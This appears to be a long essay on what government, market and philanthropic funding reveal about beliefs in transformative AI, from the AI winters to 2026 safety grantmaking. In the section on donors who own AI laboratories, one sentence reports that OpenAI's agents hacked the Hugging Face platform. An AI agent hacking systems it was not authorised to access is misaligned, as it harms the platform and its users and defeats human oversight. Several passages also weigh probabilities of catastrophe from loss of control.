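| The buyer is 25% poorer | $13 |
| The buyer is 25% poorer and as cautious as Chen's households | $32 |
| Everyone is dead | Nothing |

Someone who read these prices as probabilities would infer anything from zero to 32%, although the buyer puts the probability at 10% every time. The prediction-market prices discussed earlier avoid most of this problem because few of those events change how rich the traders are, whereas AGI probably would.

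Most of the world's savers can't both be confident that AI will make them far richer within 30 years and expect money to remain useful for buying more of the same things, because real interest rates should then be far above 2.75%. Savers who think AI will enrich other people might accept 2.75% or less, however soon they expect that to happen.

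## Government funding and the AI winters

Unlike bond buyers, governments that fund AI research rarely expect a cash return, and their reasons for funding it can change with an election, a war or a rival's announcement. Government support fell sharply in the mid-1970s and again after 1987, in periods now called AI winters. The common account that informed people stopped believing in thinking machines during these winters is partly true of the second but much less true of the first.

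### What a state buys

In the early 1960s J.C.R. Licklider ran the computing office of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). He funded AI because he thought it would lead to better systems for commanding troops, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of American government support for computing. It also credits ARPA with creating three major academic centres, whose graduates spread AI to other universities and into companies.

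Governments also fund AI to gain national standing and keep up with rivals. None of these aims requires a high chance of a breakthrough. Tools and trained people lower the break-even probability, as ordinary software sales did for the hypothetical laboratory. If officials expect a $1 billion programme to produce tools and trained people worth $900 million, and a breakthrough would be worth $1 trillion to the country, the break-even probability is 0.01%.

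Fear of falling behind can justify the same budget on its own, as it can for the large technology firms. If officials think a rival's success would cost their country $200 billion and that their own programme would halve that loss, the programme is worth $1 billion to them even if they are 99% sure the rival will fail.

Cuts are hard to interpret for the same reason. A government may cut its AI budget without changing its estimate of the chance of a breakthrough, for example because human translators are cheap, a war has made military research unpopular, or a rival has given up.

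### Small grants and large predictions

The Rockefeller Foundation was the first funder of AI as a named field. In 1955 it gave $7,500 for the summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched the field, although the official who handled the proposal was sceptical. IBM researchers had helped organise the workshop, but the company lost interest a few years later, and an internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI.

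ARPA took the opposite approach. It opened its computing office in 1962 and soon became the field's main sponsor. Project MAC, a computing project at MIT, received $2.3 million a year and spent about a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives. Computing historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that ARPA funded well-connected groups without competitive review or any promise of particular results, and reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined.

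In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to do any job that people did in organisations. ARPA's generosity does not show that its officials agreed. A third of Project MAC's budget was about $770,000 a year, or perhaps $8 million in today's money, and Haigh points out that AI spending looks small beside military computing projects of the time, such as the SAGE air defence network. He calls the field's founders "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. Licklider hoped mainly for close partnership between people and computers, and officials with that hope, a large budget and little oversight could fund Simon's research without sharing his forecast.

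### Machine translation

American agencies had high hopes for machine translation, especially from Russian, and by the mid-1960s they had spent about $20 million on it. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA then asked a scientific panel, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to assess progress. In its 1966 report, the panel concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, with no immediate or predictable prospect of becoming useful. Most American funding for machine translation then ended.

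ALPAC lowered the estimated chance of success, so this cut is better evidence of belief than most. But the committee was mainly comparing the machines with human translators, who were cheap and not in short supply. The same comparison would have justified cuts even if everyone had been sure the technology would eventually work. Suppose officials in 1966 had known for certain that machine translation would save $100 million a year starting in 2006, when Google launched its translation service. At a discount rate of 10% a year, those savings would have been worth only about $22 million in 1966, roughly what the agencies had already spent. ALPAC also recommended continued support for research on language and computers.

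### The Mansfield Amendment and DARPA's new questions

In November 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct and apparent link to a military function. Senator Mike Mansfield thought that the department was out of control, as its conduct of the Vietnam War seemed to show, and that civilian agencies should fund basic science. The amendment applied to physics and oceanography as well as AI, so members of Congress could vote for it without having any view on AI.

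*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's AI work, explains that Congress repealed the amendment a year later but the Pentagon kept the policies it had adopted to comply. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the computing office from 1969, recalled that the law forced the office to do more development and more paperwork. In its submissions to Congress on AI, the office stressed possible uses rather than theory. In 1972 ARPA became DARPA, with the added D standing for "Defense."

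George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, asked what was new about each proposal, how he would measure its success and what its milestones were. He was told that his job was to get money to good people and ask no questions, but he refused. He complained that AI researchers wanted a cashier's booth in the Pentagon.

Total spending by the computing office stagnated under Heilmeier, but the split between basic and applied research roughly reversed, from about 60% basic and 40% applied at the start of the 1970s to the opposite by the second half of the decade. With a flat total, that cut basic research by about a third and raised applied work by about half. A laboratory that depended on basic research would have seen its funding collapse even though the office's total spending did not. DARPA's whole budget also shrank after inflation between 1970 and 1976, so AI was not the only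 field affected.

Speech recognition shows how little a cancellation can reveal about a technology's prospects. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to a system that could understand continuous speech, and he planned a second five-year project to follow. He did this against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who had also chaired ALPAC and had publicly mocked the idea. Roberts wanted the system to recognize 10,000 words from any speaker, but his advisers settled on 1,000 words from a few speakers in a quiet room.

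In 1976 HARPY, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, came close to those goals and may have exceeded them. DARPA and the researchers had never agreed on the details of the test, and they argued about the result. DARPA ended the programme without the second project. Roland and Shiman write that Heilmeier cut the funding because the work missed its benchmarks. Licklider, who had returned to run the computing office during the programme, said it met its main objectives but produced no conspicuously good device.

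Anyone who thought 1,000-word recognition unlikely in 1971 should have become more optimistic by 1976, yet the funding stopped. IBM kept investing in the field, and DARPA resumed large-scale speech research in 1984, this time agreeing on the tests with the researchers beforehand. Two students from the Carnegie Mellon programme, James and Janet Baker, founded Dragon Systems, which in 1997 sold dictation software with a 23,000-word vocabulary.

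### Lighthill's thirty-nine days

Britain cut its AI funding because of a single report. In 1971 Brian Flowers, head of the Science Research Council, the main British funder of university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described his report as a layman's view of the field after two months reading its literature. He worked on it for 39 days and charged £491.40.

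Lighthill sorted the field into three parts. He approved of industrial automation and of using computers to study the brain, but dismissed the work meant to connect them, which included building general-purpose robots. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must search multiplies as problems grow. He argued that faster computers would soon lose their advantage. He praised SHRDLU, a program that answered questions in English about a table of toy blocks, but thought one success proved little.

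The Stanford researcher John McCarthy replied that the field had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start. His *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* also states that Lighthill's report was meant to help the council decide on requests for money. One request concerned Edinburgh, Britain's leading AI centre, which was pressing for an American computer that most researchers in the United States used (Lighthill, 1973, reprinted with a short introduction as *Lighthill 1973 Report*).

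Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found in the correspondence that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council was worried about costs. Haigh goes further, writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's Edinburgh laboratory. If Haigh is right, the report lent Lighthill's authority to doubts the council already had. Agar also traces Lighthill's criticisms to his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Someone with that belief could oppose general AI research without estimating its chance of success.

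Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, wrote in 1973 that he basically agreed with Lighthill. In October 1982 he and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reported on British AI again and recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. AI had made real progress in those nine years, but that may not fully explain the new recommendation.

### Fear of Japan

That year Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers that could reason with stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. It had cost about $400 million when it ended in 1992. Japan had already overtaken American makers of televisions and motorcycles, and Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor, campaigned to persuade Americans that computers would be next and called for a national plan comparable to the space shuttle.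 Feigenbaum had helped invent expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules gathered from interviews with human experts, and co-founded three companies.

Other governments responded within two years. Britain's Alvey programme had £350 million, part of it from industry. The European Community's ESPRIT programme, which covered information technology generally, began in 1984 with about 1.5 billion European currency units, half of it from companies. DARPA announced in 1983 that it planned to spend $1 billion over ten years on its Strategic Computing programme.

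A rival's announcement is a poor reason to think a technology more likely to work, and many Western experts doubted that Japan's Fifth Generation project would get far. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, describes how DARPA's supporters still used it to lobby Congress. Even sceptics might vote for the money to avoid falling behind Japan if the project succeeded.

Strategic Computing also had a real technical case. When Robert Kahn became head of DARPA's computing office in 1979, he already thought that microchips, parallel computers and AI were all close to major advances, and he took the job only on condition that the office's budget would grow. Roland and Shiman report that the budget had recovered to $82 million by 1982. The extra billion came once President Reagan was expanding the military, the Falklands War had shown what "smart" weapons could do to a modern navy,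 and Congress was afraid of Japan. Roland and Shiman find evidence for both technical and political opportunity, but Kahn's belief came years before the billion dollars, so it can't explain the timing.

Kahn was also a poor salesman for the programme. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* recounts that he considered it a fool's errand to promise specific applications of uncertain research. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was willing to make such promises and sold the programme to Washington. According to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology, he offered the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, the Navy battle-management software and the Army robotic vehicles. About 60% of the money was for industry, and most of the main software and AI contractors were established defence companies.

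The National Research Council gives federal spending on AI research from 1984 to 1988, in millions of dollars.

| Year | All federal AI research | Basic research only | DARPA's basic research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 106 | 44 | 22 |
| 1985 | 157 | 63 | 34 |
| 1986 | 252 | 82 | 41 |
| 1987 | 257 | 86 | 44 |
| 1988 | 274 | 86 | 36 |

Total funding rose 2.6-fold in four years, mostly through applied work. Officials had mostly become more willing to pay for things the armed forces might use, so the increase is not good evidence that they had become much more confident of machine intelligence. Some of the growth may also be relabelling, since the council calls the budget categories somewhat arbitrary.

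### The crash after 1987

In 1984, while the boom was still growing, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described to an AI conference a worst case in which Strategic Computing would collapse, Japan would give up, every start-up would fail and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people were calling this the "AI winter".

The first companies hurt in the AI winter of the late 1980s sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations built to run Lisp, the main programming language for AI. They lost business largely because general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others had become good enough to replace Lisp machines. Someone could therefore have bet against these companies in 1987 while being very optimistic about AI.

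Expert systems failed for reasons more closely tied to the technology. The Digital Equipment Corporation used the best-known one, XCON, to work out the parts needed for each customer's order, and claimed that XCON and a related system saved it over $40 million a year. But Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that by 1989 the company had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Programs meant to replace scarce experts needed scarce experts to maintain them, and few other firms could afford such a staff.

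DARPA had hoped that faster computers would solve the problem. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second, and Strategic Computing aimed for 30,000 rules at 12,000 a second. The hardware got fast enough, but the rules still had to come from people. The 475 rules in MYCIN, an early medical system, had taken 20 person-years to produce. At that pace, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. The systems also became harder to understand as they grew, and they could not handle raw images or sound.

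Roland and Shiman give a good deal of attention to managers and office politics, but *ARPA and SCI* objects that the people had little to do with the failures. The objection seems right for expert systems. Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987, stopped funding two companies that were building general-purpose expert systems, after four years of evidence that the approach would not scale. DARPA also gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of that year. These are among the clearest cases in this history of officials cutting funding because they had learned that something was less likely to work.

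Funders had learned about only one method. Research on neural networks, which later produced modern AI, continued under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. DARPA's leaders moved their effort to high-performance computing, which had done well. Reagan-era budget cuts also contributed to the decline in AI funding.

Federal funding continued after the companies disappeared. The total for 1988 was the highest of the five years, though DARPA's own funding for basic research fell by 18%. A deeper cut followed in the 1990s, when DARPA's information sciences budget, which included its basic AI work, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, removing much of the case for military research of every kind. Japan's project ended in 1992 without the commercial success its rivals had feared, and Alvey never received funding for a second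 phase.

Some government-funded AI research proved valuable after the funders had lost confidence in it. DART, a planning program that grew out of this research, scheduled the movement of troops and supplies in the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA's director at the time said that it had paid back the agency's thirty years of spending on AI. He had an interest in defending the agency, but even if he greatly exaggerated, DART was a useful military tool at a time when no breakthrough was in sight.

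### How deep were the winters?

A 2021 version of Wikipedia's *AI winter* gives the strongest account of the 1970s, stating that Lighthill's report led to the complete dismantling of British AI research, though its next sentence adds that work continued at Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. American accounts of the report's effect also differ. The National Research Council describes how the report prompted the Pentagon to review its own AI programme, after which money moved out of robotics. Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, said that the report "didn't affect this country".

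Haigh argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973 and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. It grew much faster than the association as a whole. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books over the decade. Haigh suspects that the story of collapse comes from the few elite laboratories that had ARPA's handshake contracts, because their researchers wrote the memoirs.

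Membership figures measure interest in the field, so they can't show that budgets held up. Students might join a field even as its grants shrink. But the National Research Council found that DARPA funding to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not stop or even fall much after 1969, though demand for interim reports and tangible results rose. The British cut seems to have been real but local, and the American one was mostly a change in what the money was for.

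Nearly everyone, including Haigh, accepts that an AI winter began in the late 1980s. A July 1990 Wall Street Journal headline, quoted in *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, reported slow growth and big cutbacks in the AI industry, and by 2010 books mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak. But the decline varied by country and partly reflected a change in terminology. AI funding in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s, and in 1997 an estimated 12,000 expert systems were in use, many inside firms that no longer called them AI.

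A reader in 1990 who took the funding cuts to mean that human-level AI was not close would have been right. The reader could have reached the same conclusion without considering funding, from the number of person-years it took to write the rules for AI systems.

### Public programmes in 2025 and 2026

Governments now talk about AI much as Simon did. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026, not around 2050 as the EU had assumed when it set its last long-term budget. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, compared AI to an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance happening at once. Rishi Sunak, as Britain's prime minister in 2023, warned that in unlikely but extreme cases people might lose control of a superintelligence. Chinese leaders have tended to stress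 applications. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027, a target that existing technology could meet.

Their headline programmes look much more like the old purchases.

| Government | Programme | Size | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Pentagon request for autonomous systems, 2026 financial year | $13.4 billion | Drones |
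| European Union | Fund for AI "gigafactories", announced February 2025 | €20 billion | Large computing centres |
| China | National AI industry fund, set up January 2025 | 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) | Stakes in Chinese AI firms |
| Britain | AI plan in the June 2025 spending review | £2 billion over several years | Public computing power and adoption |

The amounts in the table total about $47 billion, much of it spread over several years. Amazon alone expected to spend more than four times as much on capital projects in 2026. The table omits a lot of spending, including secret military work, local subsidies in China and the few billion dollars a year that American civilian agencies spend on research, but no publicly known spending is large enough to close the gap.

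The gap between what a government says about AI and what it spends is probably widest in the United States. In November 2025, a presidential order created the Genesis Mission to speed up science with AI, and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of national income, and the same share today would be more than $120 billion a year. That December, the Energy Department announced its first funding for Genesis, about $320 million.

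A group of researchers who asked von der Leyen to withdraw her forecast reported that the Commission had based it on remarks by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, so it adds little to what those companies were already telling investors. But a small budget is weak evidence that a government doesn't believe its own forecasts, because it can profit from AI without paying for it. In Wachter and Wachter's middle scenario, AI adds 20% to American GDP by 2030, or about $6 trillion a year. The federal government collects roughly 17% of GDP in tax, so it would receive about $1 trillion more a year even if it had funded no research. Companies are already spending hundreds of billions, so an official who was certain of transformative AI might reasonably leave them to build it.

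Companies have much less reason to prepare society for advanced AI than to build it. A government that expected human-level AI within a few years would therefore have to fund the preparation itself, including retraining workers, redesigning taxes that depend on wages and testing whether companies' systems are dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded public bodies that test advanced models, has about £66 million a year. Its funders don't have to think superintelligence is likely. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the institute, called the danger unlikely.

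## Philanthropic funding and stated probabilities

Private donors funded work on the dangers of advanced AI years before Britain founded its institute, and some published the probabilities behind their grants. Readers can therefore compare what these funders said they believed with what they spent.

The largest of them is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation Good Ventures. It looks for important causes that other funders neglect and where more money would help.

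### At least 10% within 20 years

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. For comparison, he gave meat grown from stem cells a 5% chance or less of competing with ordinary meat in the same period.

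Karnofsky put little weight on surveys of AI researchers, who mostly seemed to be answering off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. The advisers and three other young researchers listed the main unsolved problems in AI. None of the problems clearly needed decades of trial and error, and the group's combined judgment pointed to a chance of 10% or more.

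The forecast did not immediately lead to large grants. The two main institutes working on AI risk each had a budget of about $1 million a year, according to a 2015 report by Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that few projects were ready for funding, so the main commitment for 2016 was senior staff time. He also wrote that he would have kept AI risk as a focus area, at a lower priority, even if he had thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible. The programme's existence was therefore not evidence that he expected transformative AI soon.

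Karnofsky thought AI would do more good than harm, and his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, so the grants did not show that he expected disaster. The case for them rested on how bad such an accident would be and how few people were working to prevent it.

### The giving rule

A donor who wants to do the most good should fund a cause until the next dollar would do as much good somewhere else. For work on AI risk, that point comes when

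p × S × m = a

Here p is the chance that the harm happens without more work to prevent it, S is how much damage the harm would do to the world, m is the fraction of the harm that one more dollar would prevent, and a is the good that a dollar would do in its best alternative use. As a field gets more money, m falls, because donors fund the best projects first.

Suppose the harm would cost $10 trillion and a dollar spent elsewhere does $10 of good. Suppose also that each doubling of the field's yearly funding prevents another 0.7% of the harm, so m is 0.01 divided by total funding. The rule then gives an ideal total of p times $10 billion. The amount left for a donor to give is this total minus what others already give, which the table lists in millions of dollars.

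| Donor's estimate of p | Situation | Ideal total | Others give | Donor gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost no other funders | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| 10% | Almost no other funders | 1,000 | 2 | 998 |
| 10% | Others already fund the field | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| 10% | Few good projects, so a dollar does a twentieth as much | 50 | 2 | 48 |

A donor who thinks the harm is ten times as likely may rightly give half as much, or nothing if others already give $1 billion. Giving little therefore does not show that a donor thinks the harm is unlikely. Karnofsky's position in 2016 was closest to the last row.

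### From $168 million to $1 billion

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a team at Open Philanthropy that began around 2019 to examine the beliefs behind the organisation's priorities. One colleague summed up those beliefs as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Ajeya Cotra, a member of the team, estimated in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050, and in 2022 she moved that date to about 2040.

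Grants grew much faster than the forecasts changed. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that commitments to AI safety, security and building the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

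Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient's president, gives two reasons in that post. She and many experts had come to think that transformative AI might arrive within a few years. She also expected many new donors, and wanted to help organisations grow before the money came.

The change in belief can't explain the whole increase. Under the giving rule, with the returns assumed above, the ideal total rises in proportion to p, so a sixfold increase would require p to rise sixfold. That is impossible for anyone who started above 17%. Oehlsen also writes that most of the work is worth doing even if transformative AI is a long way off.

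Coefficient's giving to global health suggests that money was the larger cause. In July 2026 it raised that year's commitment to GiveWell, which recommends charities that help the world's poorest people, from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient said it made this increase, also nearly sixfold, because it expected donors to give more in future. It also halved the good per dollar that it required of global health grants. Halving *a* in the giving rule doubles the ideal spending on AI risk, even if forecasts stay the same.

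A change in procedure may have had a similar effect. A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This lets Coefficient fund more projects that divide opinion, as a venture firm can when it lets a single partner decide. Oehlsen still says staff time is the main limit on Coefficient's impact, so its budget partly reflects how fast it can hire.

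### The Future Fund's prize

The FTX Future Fund stated more precisely than any other large funder what would change its mind. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, financed it. When the fund opened in February 2022, it planned to give $100 million to $1 billion in its first year, and by 1 September it had awarded $160 million, Fortune (2022) reported.

That September its head, Nick Beckstead, announced prizes for essays that changed the fund's beliefs about AI. He defined AGI roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that changed the world as much as such AI would. An essay that moved one of the following probabilities to a set threshold would win $500,000.

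| Belief | Beckstead's probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |
| Catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |

The prize rose to $1.5 million for an essay that pushed the probability of AGI by 2043, or of catastrophe, below 3% or above 75%. Beckstead wrote that better answers could redirect "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". The probabilities were his own, and he noted that colleagues and the fund's donors might disagree.

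The thresholds suggest how much a belief had to change before it clearly affected the grants, since Beckstead explained that large changes would have much clearer consequences for the fund's work. If he would have spent about the same at any figure between 10% and 45%, an observer could not have told from the grants alone where in that range his estimate fell.

Readers doubted that even moving the fund's estimate to a threshold would change much. One commented that the fund would probably still pay for good solutions if the chance of catastrophe fell from 15% to 7%. This is consistent with the giving rule, under which halving p only halves the ideal total. Another pointed out that a tenfold change in the estimated cost of making AI safe would matter as much as a tenfold change in the probability, and might be easier to argue for. The $500,000 and $1.5 million prizes did not cover estimates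 of that cost.

In November 2022 FTX filed for bankruptcy and the staff of its Future Fund resigned. The fund's spending on AI risk fell to nothing within days, although its staff had not become less worried about AI. Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

### One funder, many probabilities

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes, partly so that people who had started essays for the Future Fund would publish them. The judging panel drew on both the global health and the long-term risk teams, and its members disagreed so widely that it can be misleading to speak of a single probability for a funder. Their estimates of the probability of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, and their estimates of the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070 ranged from about 5% to about 50% (Open Philanthropy, 2023).

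Multiplying the two lowest figures gives a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, and multiplying the two highest gives 22.5%, though both results are rough because the dates differ. In the giving rule's example, the ideal total would be $50 million at 0.5% and $2.25 billion at 22.5%. The organisation's single AI budget could not match both.

The contest drew 135 entries. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports that one of the two first prizes went to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish for their argument from interest rates. A separate $75,000 went to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament that the judges considered the best recent challenge to their views. Most of the winning essays were more sceptical than the judges. The organisers said that the essays had not changed the judges' views much, and that a contest asking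 for challenges would naturally reward sceptics.

Open Philanthropy also divided its money among worldviews, which limited how much any probability could affect its budget. One worldview prioritizes helping people alive today, another helping animals, and a third preventing global catastrophes. If a funder split $900 million equally among the three, AI risk could get at most $300 million, whether the funder put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or 50%.

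Even without fixed shares, a funder has little reason to respond to small changes in belief. A commenter on Beckstead's announcement gives the example of a donor who splits a budget between preparing for early AGI and preparing for late AGI. If the donor's confidence in early AGI rises from 50% to 51%, 1% of the money should move, and it will do about 1% more good than before. A ten-point change moves ten times as much money, with ten times the gain per dollar, so it matters about a hundred times more.

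### Donors who own the laboratories

Much of the new money for AI safety comes from the success of AI companies. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund.

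At Anthropic's June valuation of $965 billion, the founders' pledge would have been worth about $72 billion. Its value rose by $40 billion in five months because the share price rose, so the increase doesn't show whether the founders' view of AI risk changed. Growing AI philanthropy and high AI valuations are therefore not separate evidence of belief in radical breakthroughs.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that outside scrutiny of the leading laboratories therefore depends on how much those laboratories are worth. Redwood Research, for example, relies on Coefficient's grants and helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face.

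Funding for AI safety could also shrink if AI companies lost value. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading laboratories lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn have much of their wealth tied up in AI. That fall would cut the founders' $112 billion to about $22 billion. One of the people Chen consulted thought this might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be less useful if AI had stalled.

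Owning AI shares can give donors a selfish reason to fund AI safety. Suppose a donor has $10 billion of such shares, and an AI disaster would halve the shares' value. Work that lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point is then worth $50 million to the donor.

Some gifts to AI laboratories have also turned into commercial stakes, though not for the donors. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI over three years. It received no shares because OpenAI was still a non-profit, but Karnofsky got a board seat, which gave him some influence over safety.

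When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth roughly $130 billion. Donors had given OpenAI about $135 million in its early years, so the charity ended up with nearly $1,000 for each dollar donated, though the donors had no claim to any of it. A donor who had foreseen this possibility could have justified the gift as a way to fund future charity, even if the chance of success was small.

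Coefficient Giving has made that kind of bet more directly, through its shares in AI and biosecurity companies. In 2026 it promised some of the future proceeds to a charity that buys mosquito nets (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). Owning such shares doesn't necessarily show a belief that AI is dangerous, since someone who cared only about malaria might buy them too.

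### A small circle of friends

Critics suspect that these probabilities reflect the funders' social circle. Karnofsky described his three main advisers as "close friends" he had met through effective altruism and GiveWell. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he listed AI risk and the people and ideas of effective altruism among the subjects on which his views had changed dramatically over the same few years. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela, whom Karnofsky married, and Karnofsky and Carlsmith both later joined the company.

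Karnofsky raised the "echo chamber" problem in 2016 and tried to check his views with outsiders. He and his colleagues asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation, deliberately including likely critics, and 25 agreed. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected. The test was weak because most of the researchers had spent little time on the question, and a few prominent people who might have been very sceptical declined to talk.

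Open Philanthropy also paid outside academics to review its research, and some disagreed sharply. The economist Dietrich Vollrath put the chance of explosive economic growth at "Like 0% low". Benjamin Jones, whose estimate of the benefits of research appeared earlier, thought growth of 30% a year by 2100 very unlikely. A commenter on the Future Fund's prize argued that experts were unlikely to enter because reviews like these had not changed the funders' minds. Tom Davidson, who wrote the report on growth, replied that the reviews were more positive overall than the quotations suggested, and that they had made it less likely that he was missing something important.

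The criticism works better as an account of where the beliefs came from than as evidence that they are false. Amodei and Olah were close to the front of the field in 2016, and many experts have since moved towards their view. According to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger, who had joined to work on global health, was at first a bit sceptical of the focus on AI. He later supported the grants, but either AI's progress or his colleagues could have persuaded him.

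The social ties matter more when an observer counts how many funders agree. Beckstead had worked at Open Philanthropy before he ran the Future Fund, and he relied heavily on its reports when he explained his estimates of 20% and 15%. The estimates from these two funders, which are among the largest in AI safety, are therefore much weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be.

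## Funding and expert forecasts side by side

Philanthropic funders got their probabilities from a small group of people. Surveys of AI researchers cover more people and go back to 1972, so they are a better test of whether funding has followed informed opinion. The table lists the main surveys alongside the funding and events of the same years. Capital spending is the total for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

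| Period | What surveyed experts said | What funding did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Human-level AI in 20 years, 50 years or longer, with a median of 50 | Britain cut its AI research, and American money moved towards applied work | No human-level AI by 2022, the median date |
| 2006–2011 | In one poll 82% said over 50 years or never; two others gave even odds by 2040 and 2050 | Hardly any money for general AI; DeepMind raised $2.3 million in 2010 | Neural networks won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012 |
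| 2016–2023 | Even odds of machines beating people at every task by 2061 (2016 survey), 2060 (2022) and 2047 (2023) | Capital spending was $155 billion in 2022 and about the same in 2023 | ChatGPT came out in November 2022 |
| 2025–2026 | Most forecasts in the 2030s, some within four years | Capital spending was $381 billion in 2025 and about $800 billion in 2026 | A proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, but no system could do every job |

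Researchers' expectations changed much less than AI funding. The median estimate of the time until human-level AI was 50 years in 1972, 39 in 2011, 45 in 2016 and 37 in 2022, while yearly spending on AI grew from millions of dollars to tens of billions. The polls asked different people different questions, so small changes between them mean little. Anyone using funding to gauge expert opinion would have greatly overestimated how much researchers' confidence had grown.

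### A median of fifty years

Some of the first AI researchers expected quick success. According to one history cited in Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

By 1972 the field was less hopeful. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI. They estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with "intelligence at adult human level". Their answers split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, according to *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) puts the median of 63 answers at 50 years, or 2022. The poll seems to have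 offered only about five choices, so people who thought 35 years may have picked 50.

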